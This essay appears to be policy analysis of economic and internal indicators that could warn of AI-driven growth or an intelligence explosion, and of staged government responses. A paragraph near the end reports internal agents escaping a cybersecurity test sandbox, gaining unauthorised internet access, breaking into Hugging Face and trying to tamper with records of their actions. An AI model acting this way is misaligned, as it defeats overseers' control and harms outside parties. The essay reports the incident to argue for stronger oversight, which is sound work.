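In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) uses "singularity" for a point after which improvements in information technology make economic growth rise ever faster. Better computers alone would not cause this, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. It depends mostly on how easily information can replace these inputs.

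Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, companies use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is above 1, they switch so readily that the cheaper input takes a growing share of spending. When σ is below 1, its share shrinks. A standard formula for output, Y, is

Y = (½I^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

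I is information capital, such as computers and software, and L stands for labour and everything else. In the table, both start at 1 and only I grows. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of I × L.)

| σ | Output when I has grown 100-fold | Information's share of income | Output when I has grown 10,000-fold | Information's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% | 2.00 | 0.01% |
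| 1 | 10 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 16.7 | 72% | 652 | 86% |

With σ at 0.5, even infinitely good computers could at most double output. If σ is 1.25 instead, information contributes a growing share of output, and growth accelerates because the economy uses part of its output to build more information capital. Nordhaus simulated this second case with a constant workforce and technology that improved by 10% a year. Growth rose sharply after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages were rising by 200% a year, although capital received nearly all the income.

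Nordhaus also asked whether consumers might cause rapid growth by spending more on goods whose prices fall quickly. In American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, the shift in spending instead slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus proposed six tests for production. The table lists them, along with what happened to each in a tracker that Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab later built.

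| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | In Stanford's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | Ambiguous, σ close to 1 | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Kept |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, about 100 years away | Kept |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, could move either way |
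| Information's share of capital rises | Positive, over 100 years away | Kept |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped, no regular data |

The estimate of a century comes from extending trends. In the simulation, economic growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. The actual share was around 40% and had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years.

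This is a straight-line forecast of a process that accelerates in Nordhaus's own model. In that model, with σ at 1.25, capital's share rises from 40% to 80% once effective information capital per worker has grown 7,776-fold. That takes 64 years at 15% growth a year, but only 13 if the capital doubles every year. The simulation also fixes the rate of technological improvement at 10%, which leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT. The tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way at the time, but much weaker evidence that one was a century away.

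### What Stanford's tracker measures

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes monthly readings of 12 American indicators in its Transformation Tracker, formerly the Takeoff Tracker. *Tracking the economic singularity* explains that the lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. Companies may build a lot of capital before it raises output much, which would raise the ratio, but in a fully automated economy each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, so the ratio would fall. The lab also had to leave out the ease of substitution, which Nordhaus considered the key to the whole question, because it lacked timely estimates.

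Two of the additions measure substitution indirectly, using the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers across its whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without any human labour.

| Indicator | June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
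| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Supply-chain capital share, electronics | Neutral | Neutral |
| Supply-chain capital share, highest industry | Neutral | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Mild |
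| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Strong |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

In June, two indicators were strong, three were mild and seven were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence" of takeoff. In July, one indicator moved from neutral to mild, and the lab's conclusion stayed the same.

The lab rates each indicator in three steps:

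1. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997.
2. It simulates thousands of later values as if the trend had stopped in 2010 and the series had only fluctuated around its 2010 level since then.
3. It compares the average of the past year's data with these simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

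The second step largely determines what a strong reading means. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997 and normally deviates from its trend by about one point. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level, far beyond the 95th percentile, which is about 1.6 points above that level. It would have been rated strong as early as 2019, without any acceleration and before generative AI existed. Compared with its trend extended to 2026, it would be exactly average.

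The Stanford Digital Economy Lab deliberately made this choice so that persistent trends would count as evidence. The choice is defensible because, in Nordhaus's model, a singularity begins with a long rise in capital's share. But the lab notes that both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends, so they are not evidence that AI has changed anything. Some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement problems. An agency that wants to detect acceleration should also rate each indicator against a projection of its past trend.

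The mild ratings are not much more informative. If the other ten indicators had no trend, were independent and had nothing to do with AI, at least three of them would reach the 80th percentile by chance 32% of the time, and at least four would do so 12% of the time. Information equipment's share has also only returned to its level in the early 2000s.

### Whether GDP would move in time

The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators. People disagree about whether these measures could give warning in time. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* compares forecasting AI from economic growth to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, because both extrapolate an effect to predict its cause. New AI abilities would lead to both faster growth and a point of no return, but after delays that could easily differ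 by years.

Kokotajlo describes several ways in which the point of no return could come before economic growth accelerates. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might still pay for it. Rival superpowers could keep their best systems off the market. Power can also change hands faster than world output can grow, since Cortés conquered Mexico in two years and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. AI might also advance so much faster than companies can adopt it that annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no period at 30%.

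Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects more warning from economic data, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. The usual reasoning is that weaker systems will be profitable and widely used before anyone builds a system powerful enough to be decisive. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen, but thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world output starts to grow noticeably faster.

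So far, AI progress has sped up without a visible change in output. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025, but the tracker still rated output growth neutral nine months later. This doesn't settle the dispute, because nothing decisive has happened yet.

Another reason to expect GDP to move late is that AI services start as a small share of the economy. Suppose they make up 0.1% of it and triple every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year. Annual GDP growth over the next four years is then 2.2%, 2.6%, 3.7% and 6.9%. For the first two years, nobody could distinguish this from an ordinary upswing. The AI sector grows at the same rate throughout, so even a sharp rise in GDP growth would not prove that AI progress had accelerated.

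### The productivity J-curve

Other economists expect a slow transition, because companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Official statistics mostly count this work as a cost, although it is an investment. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

In the made-up example below, a company with 100 workers moves some of them from ordinary production to redesigning its work around AI. Output per production worker stays at 1 in the first year and then increases to 1.05, 1.15 and 1.25. The last column counts the redesign work as output worth one unit per worker.

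| Year | Workers in production | Workers on redesign | Measured output | Output including redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 94.5 | 104.5 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 109.3 | 114.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 125 | 125 |

Measured output falls by 10% in the first year, although nothing has really been lost. In the third year it grows by 16%, although the true figure is 9%. The J-curve can therefore hide progress at first and exaggerate it later. An agency that sees a sudden jump in productivity should check whether companies have just finished a period of heavy reorganisation.

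Economists disagree about where the United States is on this curve. Fortune (2026) reported in February that some already saw a productivity revival. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics pointed to information and communication industries, where output had risen while employment fell. In March the economist Alex Imas, who had earlier found no effect in the national figures, wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision now showed signs of gains from AI. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the recent pickup to factors older than generative AI. In October Messer (2026) argued in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the boom would stay invisible until companies stopped using AI to cut costs and started building new things with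 it.

Some of AI's benefit may never appear in GDP, because people get it free or for much less than they would be willing to pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates this benefit at $172 billion a year for American consumers. That is a little over half a percent of American GDP, so counting it would not reveal explosive growth.

### Weak links

When σ is below 1, the tasks that AI has not sped up can limit output. If every product needs ten equally long tasks and AI makes one of them instant, the other nine still take as long as before.

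Suppose AI takes over one more of ten tasks each year and workers move to the tasks that remain. Output per worker is then 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of tasks that AI does. It rises by 11% in the first year, has doubled after five years, and reaches ten times its starting value after nine. More than half of the total increase comes in the ninth year. Weak links can therefore delay most economic growth until late in the transition even if automation proceeds steadily. In that case, the share of tasks that AI does would give much earlier warning than output.

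If automation stops after seven tasks, however, output per worker levels off at 3.3 times its starting value, having followed exactly the same path up to that point. An agency can't tell from output data alone which of these cases it is in. It would have to study what makes the remaining tasks hard to automate.

### What interest rates should reveal

Since output moves late, some economists look instead at what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that anyone who expects AI to make them much richer has less reason to save now, and so does anyone who expects AI to kill them. If enough people think either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. A simple version of the theory is

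r = δ + p + γg,

where r is the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate, δ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction and g is expected growth in consumption. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the real rate by six percentage points.

Even a modest probability of a transition should be visible in bond yields. Suppose investors believe there is a 10% chance that within ten years humanity will be extinct or so rich that money no longer matters. A ten-year bond would have a 10% chance of being worthless to them, so its price should fall by 10%, which raises its annual yield by about one percentage point.

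When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. These explanations have opposite implications for a warning system, and interest rates alone don't show which is correct. Chow and colleagues also found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates, whereas earlier studies that used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation had found a weak or negative relationship.

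One objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, people who expect AI to bring new medicines but not raise their own income would have little reason to save less.

### What interest rates have done

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) call the recent rise in the natural real interest rate a puzzle. This is the rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have faded, and in the United States it has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, roughly what the bond example predicts. But the changes in the three days around each important AI release add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy explained none.

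*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors apparently react to AI progress, but yields move in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts.

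There are several possible explanations. Investors may have lowered their estimates of consumption growth or of the chance of an extreme outcome. AI gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. AI may also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Finally, uncertainty about the future may lead people to save more. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty was responsible, but could not decide between the other explanations.

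Central bankers also disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has raised an estimate of the long-run interest rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower. Until economists know which direction to expect, an agency can't sensibly set an alarm on interest rates, and the tracker's mild rating for July deserves little weight.

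A betting market on AI progress would be a more direct measure. In *Basil Halperin*, a podcast interview by Benzell and Fradkin, Halperin complains that no market with real money at stake covers the arrival of advanced AI over long horizons. The best he knew of was a bet on whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. A government could subsidise a better market fairly cheaply.

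### Investment, revenue and electricity

Companies have to build data centres before they can train or sell larger AI systems, so investment comes early. Carollo and colleagues report sharp increases in spending on data centres and chips, and in the prices of memory chips and other inputs. These price increases, together with higher software prices, have raised headline inflation. Much of the relevant data is public, and *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, is devoted to it. But investment reflects what companies expect and can finance, so it would also surge in a bubble.

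Revenue is harder to dismiss because customers have to think AI is worth paying for. AI developers now produce a noticeable part of the American software industry's output, although most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. In the example of an AI sector that triples every year, revenue shows the growth from the start, while GDP takes about three years to show it clearly. Revenue can mislead when developers sell below cost, or when AI companies and their suppliers are each other's main customers. It also understates progress if competition drives prices down, so an agency should track the amount of AI work sold as well as its price.

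Electricity use is difficult to fake and easy to measure, but it rises late, once data centres are running. The tracker shows a slight uptick in generation and nothing unusual in total energy use. Flat electricity use would not rule out rapid progress. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed per computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s, and better AI software can do more with the same chips. On the worked path, where the stock of chips is fixed, electricity use would hardly change while AI software improved hundreds of times over.

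### Jobs in exposed occupations

Employers may stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so young workers could be affected first. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses monthly payroll records from 25,000 American companies to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. The table shows yearly employment growth since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

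| Age group | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −3.8% | 2.0% |
| All ages | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The gap for young workers is large, but it would be easy to miss in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 hold 7.4% of the jobs in this sample, and 38% of all jobs in the sample are in the most exposed occupations. If young people are as likely as others to work in those occupations, the 5.8-point gap lowers total employment growth by less than 0.2 percentage points a year.

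It is unclear how much of this gap AI has caused. The original researchers still found the gap after accounting for interest rates and remote work and excluding technology companies. Another team found that junior hiring fell more at companies that adopted AI. But researchers in Denmark found the same pattern whether or not employers encouraged AI use, and another study attributed the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Some of the trends may also have begun before ChatGPT was released.

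An agency could still watch the gap for changes. Remote work presumably has a fairly steady effect by now, so a sudden widening would be harder to explain without AI, especially in occupations where a new AI system has just become useful. The lab found that employment fell more, or grew less, where people use AI to do whole tasks than where they work alongside it. Comparing the two kinds of use is therefore a useful check, although the measure also reflects which jobs were easy to automate in the first place.

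### Share prices in November 2026

Share prices react faster than any employment figure, but they can move in the opposite direction from AI progress. METR published its finding of faster progress on 5 November 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 5.5% the same day, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

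Share prices can fall even when AI improves. A company that earns $10 a share every year is worth $200 a share to investors who want a 5% return. Suppose better AI raises expected earnings to $12, but nervous investors now want 7%. The share is then worth $171, a fall of 14%. Tests for price bubbles would not help, because they detect explosive prices without identifying the cause. Anyone who used share prices to measure AI capability that month would have concluded that progress was faltering, when the best outside evidence pointed to acceleration.

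A fall in share prices can still slow later progress by making it harder for AI companies to raise money for chips. An agency should therefore treat share prices as a sign of how much computing power developers will be able to afford.

### Ranking the indicators by lead time

The table ranks the indicators by how early they would probably move ahead of a lasting rise in GDP growth. The lead times are rough judgements, since nobody has observed such a transition.

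| Indicator | Likely lead | How often data arrive | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Several years, if investors foresee it | Daily | Direction of the effect is disputed |
| AI share prices | Several years, if investors foresee it | Daily | Financing and politics |
| Data centre investment | Two to four years | Monthly or quarterly | Companies may misjudge demand |
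| AI revenue | One to three years | Mostly quarterly | Low prices and circular deals |
| Young workers' jobs in exposed occupations | One to two years | Monthly | Remote work and older trends |
| Electricity generation | Up to a year | Monthly | More efficient chips and software |
| Productivity growth | Little or none | Quarterly | The J-curve and later revisions |
| Capital's share of income | Little or none | Quarterly | Trends older than AI |

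The indicators that could give the earliest warning are among the hardest to interpret. Investment and revenue seem to offer the best compromise between early warning and ease of interpretation, especially if they rise together. A bubble can inflate investment for years, but revenue requires paying customers, who are harder to find.

These lead times are for economic growth. Most of the same indicators would lag behind an acceleration of AI research inside a few companies, which could happen before those companies sold anything new. Investment is the main exception, because researchers need the chips first. This supports Sarma and colleagues' recommendation to use economic data to guide policies on jobs and retraining, but not security measures.

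## Combining indicators and tying them to action

Chips, test scores, automation and revenue change at different times, and each can mislead differently. A government needs a rule for reading them together and a plan for responding when they change. Neither existed when Sarma and colleagues reviewed AI forecasting in April 2026. They concluded that the field lacked real-time indicators to warn of rapid capability gains. They admitted that their remedies would come too late if AI advances as fast as some company leaders expect, but thought that building a monitoring system that proves unnecessary would do far less harm than lacking one when it is needed.

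### Six indicators for one agency

The example system below assumes a national agency with legal access to the leading AI companies. Its indicators follow the chain of causes, from the computing power that runs AI researchers to the money that customers pay.

| Indicator | Who measures it | How often | Delay | Threshold | Latest public reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research computing power that runs AI researchers | Company, with outside audit | Monthly | 2 weeks | Doubles within six months | None |
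| Time horizon on secret software tasks | Independent evaluator | Every new model, released or not | 1 month | Three models in a row beat a forecast that doubles every 3.6 months | About 40 hours, on METR's own tasks |
| Share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision | Company, with outside audit | Monthly | 2 weeks | 50% | 26% (Anthropic, August) |
| Labour uplift | Evaluators inside the company | Quarterly | 1 month | 4 | About 2.5 (Anthropic, spring) |
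| Pace multiplier | Evaluators inside the company | Monthly | 1 month | 1.7 | 1.9 (Anthropic, since October 2025) |
| AI revenue | Statistics agency | Quarterly | 2 months | Yearly growth reaches twice its average over the past two years | Not available in this form |

An indicator counts as "on" when any one company passes the threshold. The 50% threshold comes from Sarma and colleagues, who would abandon assumptions of slow progress if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. Cotra calculates that an uplift of 4 would roughly double the pace of software progress. A pace of 1.7 is the last point at which the response schedule worked out earlier leaves enough time. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are guesses, and the agency should revise them after a year of data.

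The list includes computing power because a company that automates its research will probably shift computing power towards running AI internally, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues explain. If internal use grows faster than use by customers, automation explains the increase better than general growth does.

### What agreement between indicators is worth

Suppose each indicator goes off at 60% of the checks that come before a transition and at 10% of all other checks. As in the earlier example, a transition follows 5% of checks. In 1,000 checks, one indicator gives 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm is right 24% of the time. If two indicators make independent errors, both go off at 18 of the 50 checks before a transition but at only 9.5 of the other 950. The chance of a transition is therefore 65% when both go off, and it rises to 92% when three such indicators go off.

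Suppose that a fifth of each indicator's false alarms come from one shared fault, such as an error in company logs that all three use. The fault sets off all three indicators at 19 of the 950 quiet checks. The chance of a transition is then only 42% when two are on and 36% when three are on. The chance is slightly lower with three because the fault sets off all three every time, while a real transition does so only about a fifth of the time.

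The six indicators in the table share many possible faults. Companies supply the figures on computing power and automation, and evaluators calculate the uplift and the pace multiplier mostly from company data. Only the secret tasks and the revenue figures rely on other sources.

The same assumptions can be used to interpret incomplete data. An indicator that is on multiplies the odds of a transition by 6 (60% divided by 10%), one that is off multiplies them by 0.44 (40% divided by 90%), and a missing reading leaves them unchanged. In the public data for December 2026, the pace multiplier is on, automation and uplift are off, and the other three readings are not available in the form the system needs. These readings raise the probability from the assumed 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to about 6%.

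However, the logistic curve through Anthropic's two published readings suggests that its automation share may have passed 50% since August. If it has, the probability rises to 46%. This overstates the change, because the pace and automation figures come from the same company, and nobody has measured the 60% and 10% rates. But one monthly number that Anthropic already collects could matter more than everything else in the public data.

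### Scores, counts and expert panels

An agency could combine the indicators into a composite score by dividing each reading by its threshold and averaging the results. If all six rise from 0.6 to 0.95, the composite shows that trouble is approaching, while the number of indicators past their thresholds stays at zero. But one extreme reading can dominate the average. With five indicators at 0.5 and one at 4, the composite is 1.08 and raises an alarm. Analysts would also have to choose weights for the indicators without any past transitions to guide them.

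A "several of many" rule counts how many indicators are on. The table shows how such rules perform under the assumptions above. In the last column, a shared fault sets off all six indicators in 2% of quiet checks, while each indicator's total false alarm rate stays at 10%.

| Alarm when at least | Transitions caught | False alarms at other checks | Chance that an alarm is right | Same, with a common fault |
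|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 are on | 99.6% | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| 2 of 6 are on | 96% | 11% | 31% | 34% |
| 3 of 6 are on | 82% | 1.6% | 73% | 60% |
| 4 of 6 are on | 54% | 0.1% | 96% | 58% |

Requiring three of the six indicators looks like the best choice for costly measures. If the indicators could share a fault, requiring a fourth misses many more transitions without making alarms more reliable. The table is based on the assumption that all six indicators respond in the same period, which is too optimistic because revenue will usually respond late.

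Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a case that neither a score nor a count would handle. AI could do nearly all of a company's research while progress is still limited by how quickly people set its direction. If AI then takes over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the automation figure rises by only a few points. People who know how the company works might notice this.

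Sarma and colleagues go further and warn against tying indicators to automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute their meaning once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances. They would use indicators to structure regular assessments, with explicit triggers for reconsidering a policy but no commitment to a particular response.

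That view seems right about thresholds but too generous to committees. Experts share faults too, and Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies have overlapping social networks and incentives. They also describe Jacob Steinhardt's experiment on forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and were still doing so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. An agency should therefore choose panel members by their records on short-range questions about AI, and ask each member for a probability before they talk to one another.

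A reasonable compromise is to let the count of active indicators set the default. If three are active, the planned response begins after two weeks unless the panel publishes a reason to stop it. The panel could also start a response early. This leaves room for judgement, but disagreement within the panel no longer delays the response.

### Responses in stages

Each stage below costs more than the one before and requires more evidence.

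| Stage | Indicators on | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | 1 | Audit the reading, repeat the tests, ask every leading company for extra data | The reading proves wrong or stays below the threshold for three months |
| Prepare | 2 | Test new systems before companies use them internally, review safeguards, rehearse a pause | Fewer than two indicators are on for three months |
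| Limit | 3, including one that does not rely on company data | Cap the growth of capabilities or research computing, require human oversight, pause particular research jobs | After 90 days, unless the legislature renews it |

If all six indicators have readings and their errors are independent, the probability of a transition is about 0.5% with exactly one on, 7% with two and 50% with three. The probability with one on is lower than it would be with no data, because the five indicators that are off lower it more than the one that is on raises it. Under the cost-loss rule, cheap extra measurement can still be worthwhile at 0.5%, but a limit on development needs a much higher probability.

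The December readings would put the agency in the first stage. It would move to the second as soon as Anthropic's automation share passed 50%.

The condition on company data protects against a common fault, but because revenue moves late, it would let the results of the secret tasks block action almost on their own. The panel should be able to waive the condition if it has checked the company's records itself.

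The measures in the table draw on options that Chan and colleagues want governments to develop. These include working out with data centre operators how to pause specific AI research jobs, keeping some automated research on networks with no outside connection, and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

Such a limit would be hard to enforce through test scores. Before its recent acceleration, Anthropic's capabilities index rose by 3.9 points a quarter, and at 1.9 times that pace it rises by 7.4. A single score can easily be off by three points, nearly the whole 3.5-point difference, so an inspector couldn't tell from one quarter's results whether Anthropic had returned to its old pace. Computing power is easier to measure, so a limit on the amount available for automated research would probably work better.

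Some events should start the second stage even if the pace hasn't changed. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. Instead, they communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. None of the six indicators would detect such an incident, but it is strong evidence that a company can't contain the systems doing its research.

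### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies in advance what someone will do if a condition is met. Several AI companies have made such commitments in their safety policies, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could greatly speed up AI development. A model reaches the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

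Proving that a model had reached OpenAI's threshold would be hard, because people can disagree indefinitely about what a mid-career engineer is worth. A usable commitment specifies a measure, a threshold, the person who checks it, the person who acts, a deadline and an end date. For example, if three of the six indicators are on, the head of the agency has 14 days to order the company to freeze the computing power it uses for automated research, and the order lapses after 90 days.

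Authorising a response in advance saves time. In the earlier schedule, officials took one month to decide and three months to carry out the response. If a law has already settled the decision and companies have prepared to carry it out in one month, the whole process takes 6.4 months instead of 9.4. On the worked path, the alarm could then be set to go off at a pace multiplier of 2.3 instead of 1.7. Later alarms are less often false, so advance authorisation helps cautious officials as well as those who want to act early.

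Chan and colleagues favour preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal lawmaking. The drawback is that lawmakers would be writing orders for a situation they have never seen. The argument for advance preparation is strongest for short, reversible measures. A permanent ban should go through the ordinary legislative process.

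### Thresholds that move and figures that companies manage

When AI reaches a threshold, people often decide that the threshold was wrong. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues quoted Anthropic's policy as requiring AI to compress two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the policy used the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research instead of the average. The fastest part of a period can't be slower than its average, so the later wording probably sets a higher bar. A government can't rely on a threshold that the company it applies to can rewrite, even if Anthropic had good reasons for this change and the later wording is clearer.

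The agency should be responsible for its thresholds. It could announce changes to them six months before they take effect and keep publishing each indicator under its old definition for a year. Critics could then see whether a change had switched off an alarm.

Companies also have reasons to make their models appear to perform better, and Sarma and colleagues give two examples. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed learned this only when OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public chatbot ranking, but the version it released was quite different.

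Conversely, Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They could do this easily. Suppose AI completes 60% of a company's research with only high-level supervision. If the company adds a quick human sign-off to a third of that work, its reported share falls to 40%, below the threshold, even though the research is otherwise unchanged.

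An auditor can make this harder by choosing completed projects at random and checking how long people spent reviewing them. Comparing indicators also helps, because a sign-off lowers the automation share but not the computing power that AI researchers use, so a company would have to falsify several records consistently. The agency can also compare its figures with those the company gives investors, since the company has an incentive to show them fast progress.

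### Secrecy, abuse and delay

Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the division of computing power among research activities as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and productivity. They suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

Industry-wide figures would hide the most important case, in which one company speeds up and the others don't. If one company's pace multiplier is 1.9 and those of two others are 1.0, the average is 1.3, well below the threshold. The agency therefore needs each company's figures, though it could publish only which indicators are on. It should also let a second public body, such as the legislature's auditors, inspect the full data. Otherwise readers would have to take its conclusions on trust, as they do with the parts of METR's report that Anthropic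 redacted.

Even a bare public alarm could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues fear that rival states might threaten or attack a country that seems about to turn its lead in AI into a decisive military advantage. They propose that countries share information about incidents and agree on norms for reporting early warning indicators. Without such norms, a government might reasonably keep its alarms secret, but then nobody outside the government could check whether they were right.

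Chan and colleagues point out another risk, that badly designed rules for emergency powers could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The same thresholds should therefore apply to all companies, a court should be able to review each order quickly, and orders should expire by default. These protections reduce the risk but don't remove it, since officials would still decide which readings to audit and which to accept.

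False alarms would also delay useful work, including medical research. With a common fault, the three-of-six rule gives a false alarm at 2.9% of quiet checks. Over three years of monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 65% if the months were independent. In practice it would be somewhat lower because readings persist from month to month. If a 90-day limit halves a company's pace, one false alarm sets the company back about six weeks. That delay matters, but it is small compared with the harm the system is meant to prevent, provided officials end the limit on time.

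### What governments can already see

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act agree to report serious incidents.

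Chan and colleagues find that the mandatory frameworks either inadequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. A developer could therefore describe its safety procedures in detail without revealing how much of its research is done by AI. Incident reports don't fill this gap, because research can speed up without an incident.

They propose standard reports to governments and independent auditors on three subjects:

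- how likely an intelligence explosion is, including whether computing power, data or slow experiments are holding back progress
- whether one has begun, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of progress
- how well people control the research, including how companies decide to extend internal use and what incidents have occurred

They also suggest that independent evaluators test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. The strictest duties would apply to companies whose systems are best at AI research.

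Two companies have voluntarily accepted evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

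These arrangements could supply the uplift and pace figures for the illustrative system, at least for two companies. But they depend on the companies' continued consent. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR works at both companies, so an error in its methods could affect both sets of figures.

### Proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

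| Proposal | Who tests models | Rules for release | Limits on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Yes |

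The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the system described here. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and public use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, could require companies to set and obey limits on the growth of capabilities or development inputs. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

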